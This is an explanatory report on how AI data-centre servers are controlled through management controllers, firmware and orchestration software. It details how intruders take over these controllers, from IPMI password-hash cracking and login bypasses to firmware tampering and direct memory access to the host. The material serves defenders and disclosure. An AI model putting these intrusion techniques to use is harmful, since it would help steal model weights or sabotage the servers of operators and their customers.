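# Security of AI data centres against firmware and control-plane intrusions

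## What controls the machines in an AI data centre?

An AI data centre houses servers fitted with accelerators, which are chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Users see a login prompt, a job queue or a web page. A second set of computers and programs switches the servers on, installs their software, connects them to one another and decides whose work runs where. This second set is usually called the control plane, meaning all the software and networks that command machines, as opposed to those that carry the workloads. Because the control plane already has authority over the servers, an intruder who gains control of it may not need to break into them one by one.

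The lower part of the control plane depends on firmware, which is software stored on a hardware component and run before or beneath the operating system. The upper part is the orchestration layer, the software that installs machines, schedules jobs and configures networks and storage across a cluster. To show how these parts fit together, this section follows one AI server, the DGX B300 from the chip maker NVIDIA, from the moment it receives power. The server has eight GPUs. NVIDIA also lists eight network cards for traffic between servers, two more for storage and management traffic, and a separate, much slower network socket for remote management.

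### The controller that starts first

When a server first receives electricity, its baseboard management controller (BMC) starts while the main processors and GPUs stay off. The BMC is a small computer on the motherboard that controls the server's power, console, boot media and firmware updates. Engineers call the rest of the server, including its processors, accelerators and operating system, the host. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), describes BMCs as trusted components that work separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the system is shut down. In *Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk on BMC security, HD Moore calls the BMC a separate machine, with its own processor, memory, flash storage and user accounts, and usually its own copy of Linux. It is reachable over the network before any host firmware has run, and stays reachable after the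 host shuts down until the mains supply is cut.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage a server without going to the rack, even when the server hangs. According to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, an administrator can use the BMC on a DGX B300 to turn the machine on and off, see its screen and type on its keyboard remotely, attach remote media, read temperatures and update firmware. A BMC login therefore gives roughly the same control as standing at the machine with a keyboard and a USB stick.

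Management software commands a BMC through one of two standard interfaces. The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), whose version 2.0 dates from 2004. The newer, Redfish, is web-based, so a program sends the BMC requests much as a browser sends them to a website. IPMI's promoters (Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NEC and Intel) announced in Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020) that they planned no further updates and advised buyers to consider a more modern interface, such as Redfish. But IPMI is still in use, and the weaknesses in its specification remain. The DGX B300 supports both.

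### Ports, buses and other computers in the chassis

A BMC connects to the network through either a dedicated port or a shared one. A dedicated port has its own cable, which network staff can connect to a management network that carries only traffic to BMCs and other hardware controllers. With a shared port, the BMC sends its traffic over an internal link to the host's network card, which sorts incoming packets between the BMC and the host. Both computers then use the same cable, and the network switch applies the server's access rules to the BMC as well.

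NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B300* recommends giving each server's controller its own cabling, with virtual separation on shared cabling as the fallback. According to Moore, the board's designer decides which arrangements are possible years before anyone designs the network, the same chip often supports both, and an account with enough privilege can switch a running controller from one to the other. A diagram with two cables per server therefore does not show which arrangement is in use, and the operator has to check the setting on the controller.

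The BMC has several other links inside the chassis. The host's operating system sends it management commands over one of them, and some BMC firmware treats any command sent this way as an administrator's, without requiring a password. The BMC uses another link to present itself to the host as a USB keyboard and disk. On some Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise models, the BMC can also read and write part of the host's memory. The platform management bus connects the BMC to the network cards, power supplies and GPUs, and the BMC uses it to request information about each device.

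Many of those parts run their own firmware. For the DGX B300, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* covers the BMC, the host's start-up firmware, the GPUs, the switch chips that connect the GPUs, and the smaller chips that route and refresh signals between components. An administrator can update this firmware from outside, through the BMC and Redfish, or from inside, through the host's operating system. Closing one of these routes leaves the other open.

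The data-processing unit (DPU) is the most capable of these extra computers. It is a network card with its own processor and operating system, and it handles networking, storage traffic and security checks for the host. It also has its own BMC. A DGX B300 has two DPUs, so each server has three BMCs on the management network, including its own. Power equipment can also connect to this network. The shelf that powers NVIDIA's newer DGX Rubin NVL8 servers has a BMC port on its front, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*.

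### From power button to operating system

An administrator, or more often a program, tells the BMC to switch the host on. The host's processors first run the firmware that starts the server and loads its operating system. This firmware follows the UEFI standard, though manuals often still call it BIOS, the name of its predecessor. Most server makers base it on the same open-source code, EDK II. The firmware prepares the memory and devices, then works through a list of places where an operating system might be. NVIDIA's *SBIOS Settings* describes how to change that list, and how to switch on network boot, from a keyboard at the machine or from the BMC's remote console.

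Network boot, also known as PXE after the common standard for it, means starting a server from an image fetched over the network instead of from its own disk. Large sites rely on it because they cannot install thousands of machines by hand. Infra Controller, an open-source program for operators of GPU clouds, shows how far the automation goes. In NVIDIA's documentation, a new server passes through these steps after someone bolts it into the rack:

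1. The server's BMC asks the network for an address. Infra Controller assigns one and looks the BMC up in a list of expected machines, which also holds its initial username and password.
2. Infra Controller logs in over Redfish and records serial numbers, firmware versions, power state and boot order. If the firmware is too old, it installs a newer version.
3. It works out from serial numbers which DPU sits in which host, then makes the DPU restart from the network and install its own software.
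4. It adjusts the host's UEFI settings, puts the DPU first in the boot order and restarts the host, which fetches a small program that takes inventory and runs tests.

Infra Controller sets its hosts to try network boot at every start, even after installation, and then to go on to a local disk if they find a bootable one. The boot server therefore takes part in every restart, so a fault in it, or in the host code that talks to it, matters for as long as the machine is in service.

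### The software that runs the cluster

Once a server has been tested and has an operating system, the orchestration layer assigns it work. This layer's functions are easiest to see in Mission Control, NVIDIA's management suite for clusters of its own servers. In the suite's manual, NVIDIA uses "control plane" more narrowly, to mean only the management platform and its supporting services.

Two machines known as head nodes provision the other servers by deploying operating systems from master copies, so an altered master copy would spread to every server installed from it. Scheduling software then manages the jobs that run on the servers. Slurm, a scheduler that supercomputing centres have long used, queues each job a researcher submits and starts it when the number of servers the researcher requested is free. Kubernetes, which originated in web services, keeps a declared set of programs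 running and restarts them when they fail.

Kubernetes runs those programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other containers. Containers on one server normally share a single operating-system kernel, so their isolation depends on that kernel and on the software that sets the containers up. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, isolates them from one another.

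Fabric management does a similar job for the network. Large training runs spread over many servers whose GPUs constantly exchange data, and separate programs control which of them are allowed to communicate. On InfiniBand, a fast network common in such clusters, the manager assigns keys that group ports into partitions. Another manager partitions NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, and on Ethernet the DPUs enforce the boundaries. Monitoring collects temperatures, error counts and logs. In some Mission Control versions, it also has some control over the machines, because it can respond to this data by isolating faulty hardware and restarting jobs.

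These functions need very little hardware. NVIDIA's (2025) reference design for a cluster of 576 DGX B300 servers, or 4,608 GPUs, has seven control servers: two for provisioning and general management, three for Kubernetes and two where users log in to Slurm. An in-band network carries provisioning, user access and traffic between services. A separate out-of-band network of 69 switches connects to the BMCs, storage, power units and the management ports of other switches. The separation is weaker than the names suggest, because the two general management servers connect to both networks. The networks also share physical equipment higher up, where switch configuration keeps them apart.

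### Who holds the controls

Hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large numbers of data centres, design much of their own hardware and write much of their own control software. Cloudflare, a smaller company with an internet-services network in more than 270 cities, also has servers built to its own specifications, but it has still had to rely on a manufacturer to fix firmware. Chamorro and Weekly recount in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that some of its servers had BMC firmware with known flaws, and the company had to get a patch from Quanta, which made them. It then decided to move to OpenBMC, an open-source firmware that its own engineers could build and repair.

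Smaller GPU clouds more often buy finished servers, with the makers' BMC firmware, and run control software written by others. Which software suits them depends largely on whether they serve tenants, meaning customers whose workloads share the provider's infrastructure. NVIDIA advises these providers that Mission Control suits a single tenant, and it offers Infra Controller for shared infrastructure. One installation of Infra Controller manages all tenants' machines, which saves work but gives one program control over the machines of every customer at the site. A company that buys a whole cluster for itself has a simpler arrangement, because it owns the hardware and either runs all the layers or pays someone to run them.

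The division is most delicate on bare metal, where a tenant rents whole machines. The tenant then has full control of the host's operating system, including the host's end of those links inside the chassis. The provider must keep control of everything underneath: the BMC, the UEFI settings, the DPU and the network fabrics. Infra Controller disables the host's path to its BMC, blocks the network route to it, and offers the tenant a text console through a gateway that checks who currently rents the machine. It also wipes the server between tenants. One of its stated design principles is "The machine is untrustworthy". The same principle applies to the DPU in the setup that NVIDIA calls zero trust, where the DPU appears to the host as an ordinary network card and the host cannot access the management functions behind it. The tenant patches its own operating system and builds its own Slurm or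 Kubernetes cluster on top, so a bare-metal site can contain many orchestration layers that the provider does not run.

### What an intruder is after

The first aim is theft, above all of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the policy institute IAPS describes attackers who move weights out through the main network, the management network or covert channels. It says the files' terabyte scale helps the defender, because moving that much data unnoticed is hard. That advantage is limited, because the BMC port on a DGX B300 could transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours at its rated speed of one gigabit per second. A BMC would probably be slower in practice, but an intruder who can stay for weeks does not need the full speed.

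Sabotage is the second aim. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the sabotage or poisoning of training runs alongside theft. Control of power and firmware would also let an intruder damage or disable hardware. Operators would notice a dead server but might miss subtle changes to a training run.

The third is lasting access, which mostly serves the other two. An implant is malicious code left in firmware so that access survives reinstallation of the operating system. The BMC suits this well because its firmware, settings and accounts are stored in flash memory that reinstalling the host's operating system does not change. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, warned in 2023 that attackers could use this firmware to control a server remotely while bypassing ordinary security tools. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026)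 adds misuse of the models to theft and manipulation. Misuse does not require copying a model if the intruder can use it where it runs.

News about such attacks often fails to distinguish between vulnerabilities, exploit chains and real intrusions. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by NVIDIA's security researchers, reports 18 of them in a widely used BMC firmware, with nine working exploits. The researchers also built an exploit chain, which is several vulnerabilities used in sequence, each giving the access that the next one needs. Already logged in to the BMC, they used one flaw to switch on a hidden download function and a second to download files that should have been blocked, including the password file. All of this happened in a laboratory, and the firmware's maker issued patches.

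An exposed machine is one that an attacker can reach. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a count of BMCs that answer on the public internet. It does not measure how many of them are vulnerable, meaning that they have a usable flaw, or compromised, meaning that an intruder controls them. Some of Cloudflare's BMCs were vulnerable, but none was reachable from outside its data centres, and its logs showed no malicious activity. The logs are reasonable evidence that none was compromised, though weaker than they would be for an ordinary server, because a compromised BMC could falsify the records it produces.

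## How can an intruder take over a server's management controller?

An intruder can attack a BMC from three places. Anyone who can reach the BMC's IPMI or Redfish service over the network can try to log in or look for a flaw in the login. An intruder with root (the operating system's highest level of rights) on the host can use the host's links to the BMC inside the chassis, several of which require no BMC password. A component on the platform management bus, such as a network card with altered firmware, can attack the BMC through its replies to the BMC's queries.

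The amount of control an intruder gains also varies. An ordinary account may only be able to read sensors or open the host's text console. An administrator account can create other accounts and install firmware. An intruder who runs their own code on the BMC can do more than any account allows, including falsifying what the BMC reports. A single flaw rarely gives an outsider full control, so researchers usually combine several.

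### The IPMI login

The oldest way in over the network follows from the design of IPMI 2.0 itself. A login has four steps:

1. The caller opens a session, and the two sides agree on which algorithms to use.
2. The caller sends a username and a random number.
3. The BMC replies with its own random number and a keyed hash. This is a short fingerprint of the session's details, computed with the account's password as the key.
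4. The caller sends back a keyed hash of its own. If it is correct, the BMC opens the session.

Step 3 lets the caller check that it has reached the real BMC, since only a machine that has the password could compute that fingerprint. But the BMC sends the fingerprint to any caller that names a valid account, before the caller has proved that it has the password. The CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, records this weakness as CVE-2013-4786.

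The caller knows every input to the fingerprint except the password. An attacker can therefore stop after step 3 and test passwords on their own hardware, computing the fingerprint for each guess and comparing it with the BMC's. The guesses never reach the BMC, so it can't log them or lock the account in response.

The BMC needs the password itself to compute the fingerprint, so it has to store every IPMI password in a form it can recover. A well-built website stores only a one-way hash, which it can use to check a password but can't turn back into the original. The BMC can encrypt its stored passwords, but it must also have access to the key.

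How much an intruder gains by reading the password store depends on where its key is kept. Moore compared several makers' designs. OpenBMC keeps the key material in a file beside the passwords, so an intruder who can read both gets every account on that one controller. Supermicro built a single key into its firmware, so anyone who extracts it from a public firmware file can open a password store exported from any controller in that product family. Lenovo keeps a separate key in a secure chip on each board, and that key opens only that board's store.

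Makers cannot stop a BMC from handing out password hashes and still follow the IPMI standard, which its promoters no longer update. The security researcher Dan Farmer published this weakness in 2013, along with a setting that turns off authentication so that a valid username is enough to log in. Operators can disable that setting, as well as the empty-username logins that some BMCs accept. To prevent the BMC from handing out hashes, they have to switch off IPMI over the network. If they cannot, the password has to withstand guessing.

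### How long a password lasts

Suppose an attacker can test a billion passwords a second, a round figure chosen for illustration.

| Password | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 8 characters from a set of 34 | about 1.8 trillion | about 30 minutes |
| 16 random letters and digits | about 4.8 × 10^28 | about 1.5 trillion years |

On average, the attacker finds the password after trying half of the possibilities. The last row assumes each character can be a capital letter, a lowercase letter or a digit, which gives 62 choices. An attacker working a thousand times faster would try every password in the middle row in about two seconds, but would still need about 1.5 billion years for the last row.

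According to Moore, HPE prints a password in one of the two weaker formats on the label of each server with its iLO controller. Each unit has its own password, so an attacker can't look it up in a manual, but it is short enough to guess. By cracking hashes that BMCs had given out, Moore found 694 HPE controllers in service, at 84 organisations, that still had their factory password. The true number in that sample is probably higher, because only the search of the eight-digit passwords was complete. Of the 694, 269 were running the last firmware HPE released for their model, so keeping the firmware up to date had not helped.

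Researchers at Lava, whose count of exposed BMCs Mitchell reported, could recover unique factory passwords on modern Supermicro and HPE hardware in an hour or less, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026). The technology news site TechSpot, covering Moore's work, reports that Supermicro's and Dell's longer factory passwords take hours to days to recover, depending on the attacker's computing power. Two of the Supermicro systems in Lava's study belonged to an unnamed GPU cloud provider, btw.media reports. The researchers did not log in, and the provider later fixed the exposure.

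A long random password, different on every server, defeats offline guessing without any patch, but it does not protect against a flaw that lets an intruder skip the password check.

### The AMI MegaRAC bypass

American Megatrends (AMI) writes BMC firmware called MegaRAC, which many server makers build into their products. In 2023, Eclypsium, a firmware security company, reported serious flaws in MegaRAC that an attacker could use either through Redfish or from a compromised host. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed another flaw, CVE-2024-54085, which has the maximum severity score of 10.0. It lets an attacker get past the Redfish login without a username or password.

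Redfish normally requires a login, but MegaRAC could accept requests without one if they came over the host's internal connection to the BMC. The flaw was that the firmware relied on information in the request itself to decide whether it came from inside the server, so an outsider could forge that information and pass as the host. A sound check has to use something the caller cannot set, such as which physical connection delivered the request.

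An attacker needs only to reach the Redfish service to gain full control of the BMC. AMI released a fix in March 2025, but each server maker then had to build it into its own firmware, and each operator had to install the update.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in products from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack. The HPE product was the Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server built for AI work. Many more makers use MegaRAC. *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*, a notice from runZero, the security company Moore co-founded, includes a 2022 list of them that names AMD, Dell, Gigabyte, Lenovo, NVIDIA and Quanta, among others. The list does not show which of their products had this flaw, because makers use different versions of MegaRAC and add their own code.

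On 25 June 2025 CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Moore.

Cisco, like AMI, has got a web login wrong. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes CVE-2026-20093, a flaw in how Cisco's controllers handled password changes. It let a caller who had not logged in change any user's password, including an administrator's, and has a severity score of 9.8. Moving from IPMI to Redfish gets rid of the leaked hashes, but the operator still depends on the quality of the maker's web code.

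### NVIDIA's study of one firmware

NVIDIA's study, which produced the 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits mentioned earlier, also examined AMI's firmware. The researchers had no source code, so they reverse-engineered a firmware image taken from a device, working out how it behaved from the compiled programs. An outside attacker with the same image could do the same.

They began with the IPMI login and found that it still had the 2013 weakness. An attacker needs a valid username to exploit it, and the BMC revealed that too. It compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so a slightly slower reply meant that more of the guess was right. An attacker who worked out a username this way could collect the hash and guess the password offline.

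Other flaws required a login but gave much more access than that login should have allowed. The BMC encrypted its user database but stored the keys alongside it, and one of its programming interfaces let a logged-in user query the database. The researchers could therefore use one account to get the usernames and passwords of all the others. Another interface let a logged-in user read and change the working memory of the program that handles IPMI. The laboratory exploit chain that retrieved the BMC's password file started with this flaw.

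An attacker could exploit the most serious flaw reported in the study without logging in. While handling a login attempt, the BMC copied the data it received into a fixed amount of memory without checking whether it would fit. Data that was too long overwrote what was stored next to it, including a record of what the program should run next. NVIDIA's team used this error to run its own code on the BMC.

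Errors like this also occur in phones, browsers and servers, where several standard protections make them harder to use. The firmware lacked all of the following:

- a rule that the processor must not run code from the stack, the part of memory that the overflow had reached
- stack cookies, which are marker values whose change reveals that something has overwritten memory
- address space layout randomisation, which moves programs around in memory so that an attacker cannot know where anything is
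- control flow integrity, which checks that a program only jumps to places its authors intended
- sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach after an attacker takes it over

None of these protections would have removed the flaw, but an attacker would probably have needed further flaws to get around them. NVIDIA's team reported that the exploit was not difficult to write without them. The team studied one firmware package, so its results do not establish how common these gaps are. Moore found some of the same protections missing from HPE's iLO 4, which comes from a different maker and runs a different operating system.

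### The login flaws of 2026

Moore returned to IPMI in 2026. Only one flaw in the protocol's login code had become public since 2013, a bypass that Google's researchers found in OpenBMC in 2021. According to the vulnerability database Vulners, it let an attacker gain full control of the system by sending specially made IPMI messages. Moore's team, using AI models for much of the analysis, unpacked 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, ran some of the programs in emulation, and tested its findings on nine physical servers.

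The result was 123 confirmed flaws, nine of them critical and 14 of high severity. Some are in serial consoles and power equipment rather than BMCs. runZero lists OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu among the affected products. The flaws that weaken the login fall into a few classes.

Some BMCs accept the steps of an IPMI login out of order. The login is secure only if the steps run in sequence, because each one fills in data that the next one checks. If a caller skips or repeats a step, these BMCs may check the caller's proof of identity against blank or leftover data instead of the account's real password, or attach an existing session to a different user. TechSpot lists HPE's iLO, Supermicro, OpenBMC, and OpenBMC-based controllers from H3C and NVIDIA as affected. Moore's results include NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the DPU in the DGX B300.

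**Some BMCs let the sender switch off a session's protections.** When the two sides open a session, they normally agree to encrypt the traffic and to attach a keyed hash to each packet, which proves who sent it and that nobody has altered it. Moore found that the BMC did not enforce this agreement in three separate codebases. It checked each packet's header to see whether the sender had used the protections, and accepted the command even if the sender had used neither.

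This second class of flaw lets an intruder insert commands into another user's session, with that user's rights. The intruder needs an open session, which is easy to find where monitoring software keeps one running, and the session's identifier. The identifier travels unencrypted, so anyone who can watch the traffic can read it. On some Supermicro controllers the identifier is also predictable, so an intruder can attack without seeing the traffic.

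**Fixed keys.** Some controllers accept a key that is identical on every unit. Makers publish firmware for customers to download, so anyone can extract such a key and use it as a credential. TechSpot reports such keys in products from Supermicro, OpenBMC, Huawei and Dell. In one Huawei firmware, a default key for SNMP, a protocol for monitoring equipment, gives full administrator rights. An operator who changes the account's password is still exposed, because the change does not remove the key.

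Moore also found memory errors like the one in NVIDIA's study. HPE's iLO has an SSH service that administrators use to type commands remotely. A faulty length check in this service lets an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. Moore used this flaw to retrieve the factory password from an iLO 4.

*Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) described the flaws as largely unpatched across HPE, Supermicro, Dell and OpenBMC as of 10 August 2026, and reported that some affected machines carry a million dollars' worth of GPUs. Moore's team had drafted 35 advisories for eight makers. Moore left the individual flaws out of the DEF CON version of the talk to give makers time to fix them.

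On 15 September Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code. Some let an intruder bypass the login, and others let a user gain extra privileges. In early December runZero's general notice still described the technical details of individual flaws as forthcoming and advised operators to watch for advisories from their servers' makers. Operators of OpenBMC machines have to do this anyway, because a fix to the shared code reaches a server only when its maker builds a new release.

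### When the intruder needs a login

An intruder needs a valid login to exploit most of the 123 flaws. However, Moore built four exploit chains that give an intruder administrator rights without a credential, on firmware from three makers. These chains deserve the most urgent attention because the intruder needs only a network path to the BMC. The risk from the other flaws depends on how easily an intruder can get an account and how much that account can do.

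An intruder can often get a BMC's password easily, either by guessing it from its hash or by trying the default that some makers set on every unit and print in the manual. An intruder can also go through software that already has the passwords. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Ironic, a program that cloud operators use to install physical servers. A user who had permission to install a server but didn't know its BMC's password could still make Ironic send commands to the BMC that the access rules should have blocked.

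An intruder can also turn a low-privilege account into a more powerful one. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes a flaw in its version of OpenBMC, CVE-2026-7868, that let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators. IBM has released fixed firmware. Moore found two flaws in one maker's Redfish service that let any logged-in user tamper with database queries. One of them could be exploited before the BMC had checked the user's permissions. If an operator gives monitoring software a low-privilege account, someone who steals it may therefore be able to do more than the account is meant to allow.

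An administrator can usually run their own code on the BMC. Some controllers accept unsigned firmware, which lacks cryptographic proof that it came from the maker. Others accept older official versions, which bring back flaws the maker has since fixed. Moore also found a controller that restored its settings from a backup file without checking who had made the file, so an administrator could use an altered backup to plant a program that ran at every start (CVE-2026-65221). Moore rates this flaw as medium severity, presumably because exploiting it requires an administrator's login, but an outsider who combined it with one of the login bypasses would gain lasting control.

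### From the host

An intruder with root on the host may not need any of these flaws. Some firmware, including OpenBMC, gives administrator rights to every command sent over the IPMI link inside the chassis, so the intruder can add a BMC account, change a password or install firmware. OpenBMC has a filter that limits the link to approved commands, but someone has to switch it on. Lenovo makes the level of rights adjustable. HPE offers, as a feature, a separate internal channel that automatically logs host programs in with full Redfish rights.

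A BMC account created in this way also works over the network, so an intruder who has root for an hour can keep access to the BMC after the owner has cleaned up the host. The danger is greatest on bare metal, where every tenant has root. That is why Infra Controller disables the host's path to the BMC.

Closing the IPMI link may not be enough, because the BMC's chip can offer another way in. Many BMCs use chips from ASPEED, and the AST2400 and AST2500 models contain four hardware bridges between the host and the controller. An intruder with root on the host can use these bridges to read and write any part of the BMC's memory, including running programs, and to reach the flash storage that holds its firmware. The attack needs no BMC account and sends nothing over the management network, so firewalls and monitoring there would not block or detect it.

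Researchers made this vulnerability public in January 2019 as CVE-2019-6260, or Pantsdown. The engineer JessFraz describes it as a requested feature that caused a vulnerability. The chips ship with the bridges switched on, and the fix is BMC firmware that switches each one off. According to Moore, affected products continued to ship for years afterwards.

In the DEF CON version of the talk, Moore says the problem extends to the newer AST2600. Moore also mentions new methods and warns that an attacker can clear protections after the firmware has set them. If this is true of servers in use, closing the bridges once at start-up would not completely fix the problem. Moore has published few details, so operators cannot yet tell which products are affected.

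The host may also have a network connection to the BMC inside the chassis. Its traffic does not pass through a switch, so the management network's access rules do not apply. If this connection is open, an intruder on the host could use it to try many of the network attacks described above, including the request for a password hash.

### From a component inside the server

When the BMC queries the devices on the platform management bus, each one replies with a description of itself. Moore points out that nothing on the bus authenticates these devices, so the BMC accepts a reply from anything connected to it. Each reply also gives its own length and item count, which some BMC firmware uses without checking. A false value can cause the same kind of memory error as an overlong login attempt. Moore found one such error in the code that handles firmware updates for these devices, and it occurs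 before the BMC checks the update's signature.

To attack over the bus, an intruder has to control a part inside the server. This could be a counterfeit or second-hand component, or a genuine network card whose firmware the intruder has already altered. An altered network card seems the most plausible in a large AI cluster, where each server has many network cards and an intruder might be able to reach one from the host. The bus is still the least proven of the three positions. Moore's four attack chains that need no login all start from the network, and the talk describes flawed code for the bus but no complete attack.

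## What can an intruder do from the management controller?

An intruder needs only an account on a BMC to switch a server off. To steal model weights or tamper with a training run, the intruder has to get from the BMC to the host, or to storage that the host can read. Moore divides the path into five steps: from no login to a session with few rights, then to administrator, to root on the BMC, to the BMC's stored firmware, and to the host. Moore's team got as far as administrator or root by combining flaws. Moore says of the last two steps that "firmware is tough, host more-so".

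An intruder can also skip the third and fourth steps. With administrator access, they can restart the host from their own disk image without running any code on the BMC, so blocking those steps does not protect the host.

### From login to stored firmware

The login is the first barrier. Moore's four exploit chains that need no credential bypassed it and gained administrator access. Moore also found a command injection flaw in one maker's web service, which makes the BMC run part of a caller's input as a command. This flaw gave root access without a login, so an outsider could complete the first three steps at once.

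After login, the account's level of rights should limit the intruder. IPMI firmware assigns each command a minimum level, and Moore compared these assignments across product lines:

| Level | What the firmware allows from this level up |
|---|---|
| Callback (lowest) | The host's text console, on 19 of 22 product lines |
| User | Changes to the identity data on the host's memory modules, on HPE's iLO 4 and iLO 5 |
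| Operator | Host power, on 24 of 25 product lines, and choice of boot device, on 25 of 26 |
| Administrator | Accounts and firmware updates |

These are the levels written in the firmware, and Moore cautions that a device may enforce different ones. If devices follow the levels in the firmware, an operator account is enough for an intruder to restart a server and choose what it boots from.

Some flaws remove the limits on an account with few rights. Moore's methods for getting from a weak IPMI account to administrator work only on BMCs that accept unprotected packets. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-3821* (2026) records a flaw, which Eclypsium found in two Supermicro boards, that lets a user with few rights run code on the BMC.

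An administrator can use all the BMC's functions but is not supposed to run programs on it. The usual way around this restriction is again command injection. Penetration testers at CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, found such a flaw in the email settings of Supermicro's BMC firmware. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists 23 affected motherboards and warns of "permanent compromise of the controller". Supermicro has prepared new firmware and knows of no malicious use of the flaw. Moore found two more such flaws, one of which needs only operator rights, but reports that they are less common than they used to be. Some makers' firmware makes an intrusion easier because it has commands that let an administrator read and write the BMC's entire memory, which amounts to running code.

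A program in the BMC's working memory disappears when the BMC restarts. To alter the stored firmware, an intruder normally has to get past a check of the maker's digital signature. Ivanov (2026) recounts in *Have you patched?* that Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes to make this check work. The first flaw became public in January 2025. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, then defeated the first fix and later the second.

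The check used a table inside the uploaded file to decide which parts the signature had to cover. By supplying a false table, the researchers could add their own code to an image that still passed. On one of the two boards they tested, the code ran even when the root of trust, the component that all other firmware checks depend on, was switched on.

Ivanov considers the January 2026 patches effective, and they also block downgrades to older, flawed versions. But on that same board, the new checks run inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an intruder who already has root there, as one at the fourth step does, might be able to bypass them.

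TechSpot reports that Moore's results include firmware-level flaws affecting H3C and Dell as well as Supermicro. One maker's updates carried only a checksum, which detects accidental damage but not tampering. Another maker's BMC took the key for checking signatures from a file that a user could replace.

### Restarting the host

An intruder who controls the BMC can reach the host most easily through ordinary administrative functions. After taking control of a BMC, NVIDIA's team opened the remote console and changed the options of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. This gave them a command prompt on the host without a host password.

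Soler and Waisman (2018), in *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, describe the same method on a Dell server and another that they prefer, in which the intruder prepares a disk image that plants a backdoor in Windows or Linux, attaches it as a virtual CD and restarts the machine. They call both methods "very noisy". They also suggest quieter methods that they did not test, such as attacking the host's USB drivers through the BMC's virtual devices.

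Three protections help here, and each covers a different part of the problem:

- **Secure Boot** is a UEFI function that lets a server start only software signed with a key it trusts. It stops an altered boot loader or kernel. It does not stop an intruder from starting an ordinary signed Linux image from the virtual CD and reading the disk with it.
- **A UEFI password** keeps someone at the remote console from changing the firmware settings. NVIDIA's team found Secure Boot off on their test machine, and noted that they could have turned it off through the BMC if the UEFI had no password.
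- **Disk encryption** makes the disk unreadable to a foreign operating system. The disk in NVIDIA's test was unencrypted and still held old firmware update files, which the team used to study the BMC further.

Disk encryption protects less if the server unlocks its disk automatically at every start, as unattended machines usually must. An intruder may then get a command prompt with the disk unlocked just by changing the boot loader's options, unless the server releases the key only when its boot settings are unchanged.

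### Changing settings and flash memory

The host stores its UEFI firmware and settings in a flash chip on the motherboard. NVIDIA's team found that the BMC had an interface for reading and writing this chip directly. They used it to change the stored settings and confirmed that this turned off Secure Boot.

A UEFI password probably would not have stopped them, because it guards the settings menu and a direct write to the chip bypasses that menu. A separate component that checks the host's firmware before the processor runs it can stop the write, or at least reveal it.

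BMC makers have added many commands that act on the host. Of the 1,498 entries in Moore's inventory of 19 makers' firmware, 405 concern firmware settings and boot control, including UEFI passwords, and another 252 access the host's chips, memory or firmware storage. An intruder may therefore be able to change the UEFI password on some products, though the inventory does not show that each command works.

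### Direct memory access

Restarting a host clears its memory and interrupts its work. An intruder can avoid both by using direct memory access, which network cards, disks and other devices normally use to read and write the host's memory without involving its processor. On some servers the BMC can also do this, without the host's operating system detecting it. The intruder needs to run code on the BMC, so this route usually requires the third step.

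The clearest evidence comes from HPE's iLO 4 management controller. In *Subverting your server through its BMC*, Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny (2018) used direct memory access to take over the host's operating system completely. Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* describes connecting the iLO 4 to PCILeech, an existing tool for reading a computer's memory from outside its operating system. According to Moore, researchers used the technique in 2019 to rescue a machine locked by the NotPetya malware by reading the encryption keys from its memory.

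By itself, the iLO 4 can access only a fixed 16-megabyte window of host memory. Moore says that loading HPE's driver on the host gives it access to the rest, so an operator can reduce the exposure by not loading the driver. The hardware in Dell's controllers varies. A researcher read host memory from one in 2019, but Soler and Waisman could not use this method on their system.

Moore's work on servers with ASPEED chips is unfinished. The older AST2400 and AST2500 can reach only the first four gibibytes of host memory. On the AST2600, Moore found a way to write to any address but not to read. Writing may be enough to take over a host, but an intruder cannot copy data out by writing alone.

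The main protection is the IOMMU, a part of the processor that limits which memory each device can reach. Moore found that it gives meaningful protection on ASPEED systems. However, it depends on the UEFI settings, and Moore describes ways to disable it on some Supermicro servers by changing those settings from the BMC. The IOMMU also needs patches. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) lists flaws in AMD server processors that affect the IOMMU and SEV-SNP, AMD's system for encrypting the memory of virtual machines.

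### What survives a clean-up

Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks leaves the BMC's flash untouched. A BMC firmware update does write to it, but the BMC itself carries out the update and reports the result, so a compromised BMC can fake both, as the iLOBleed implant did.

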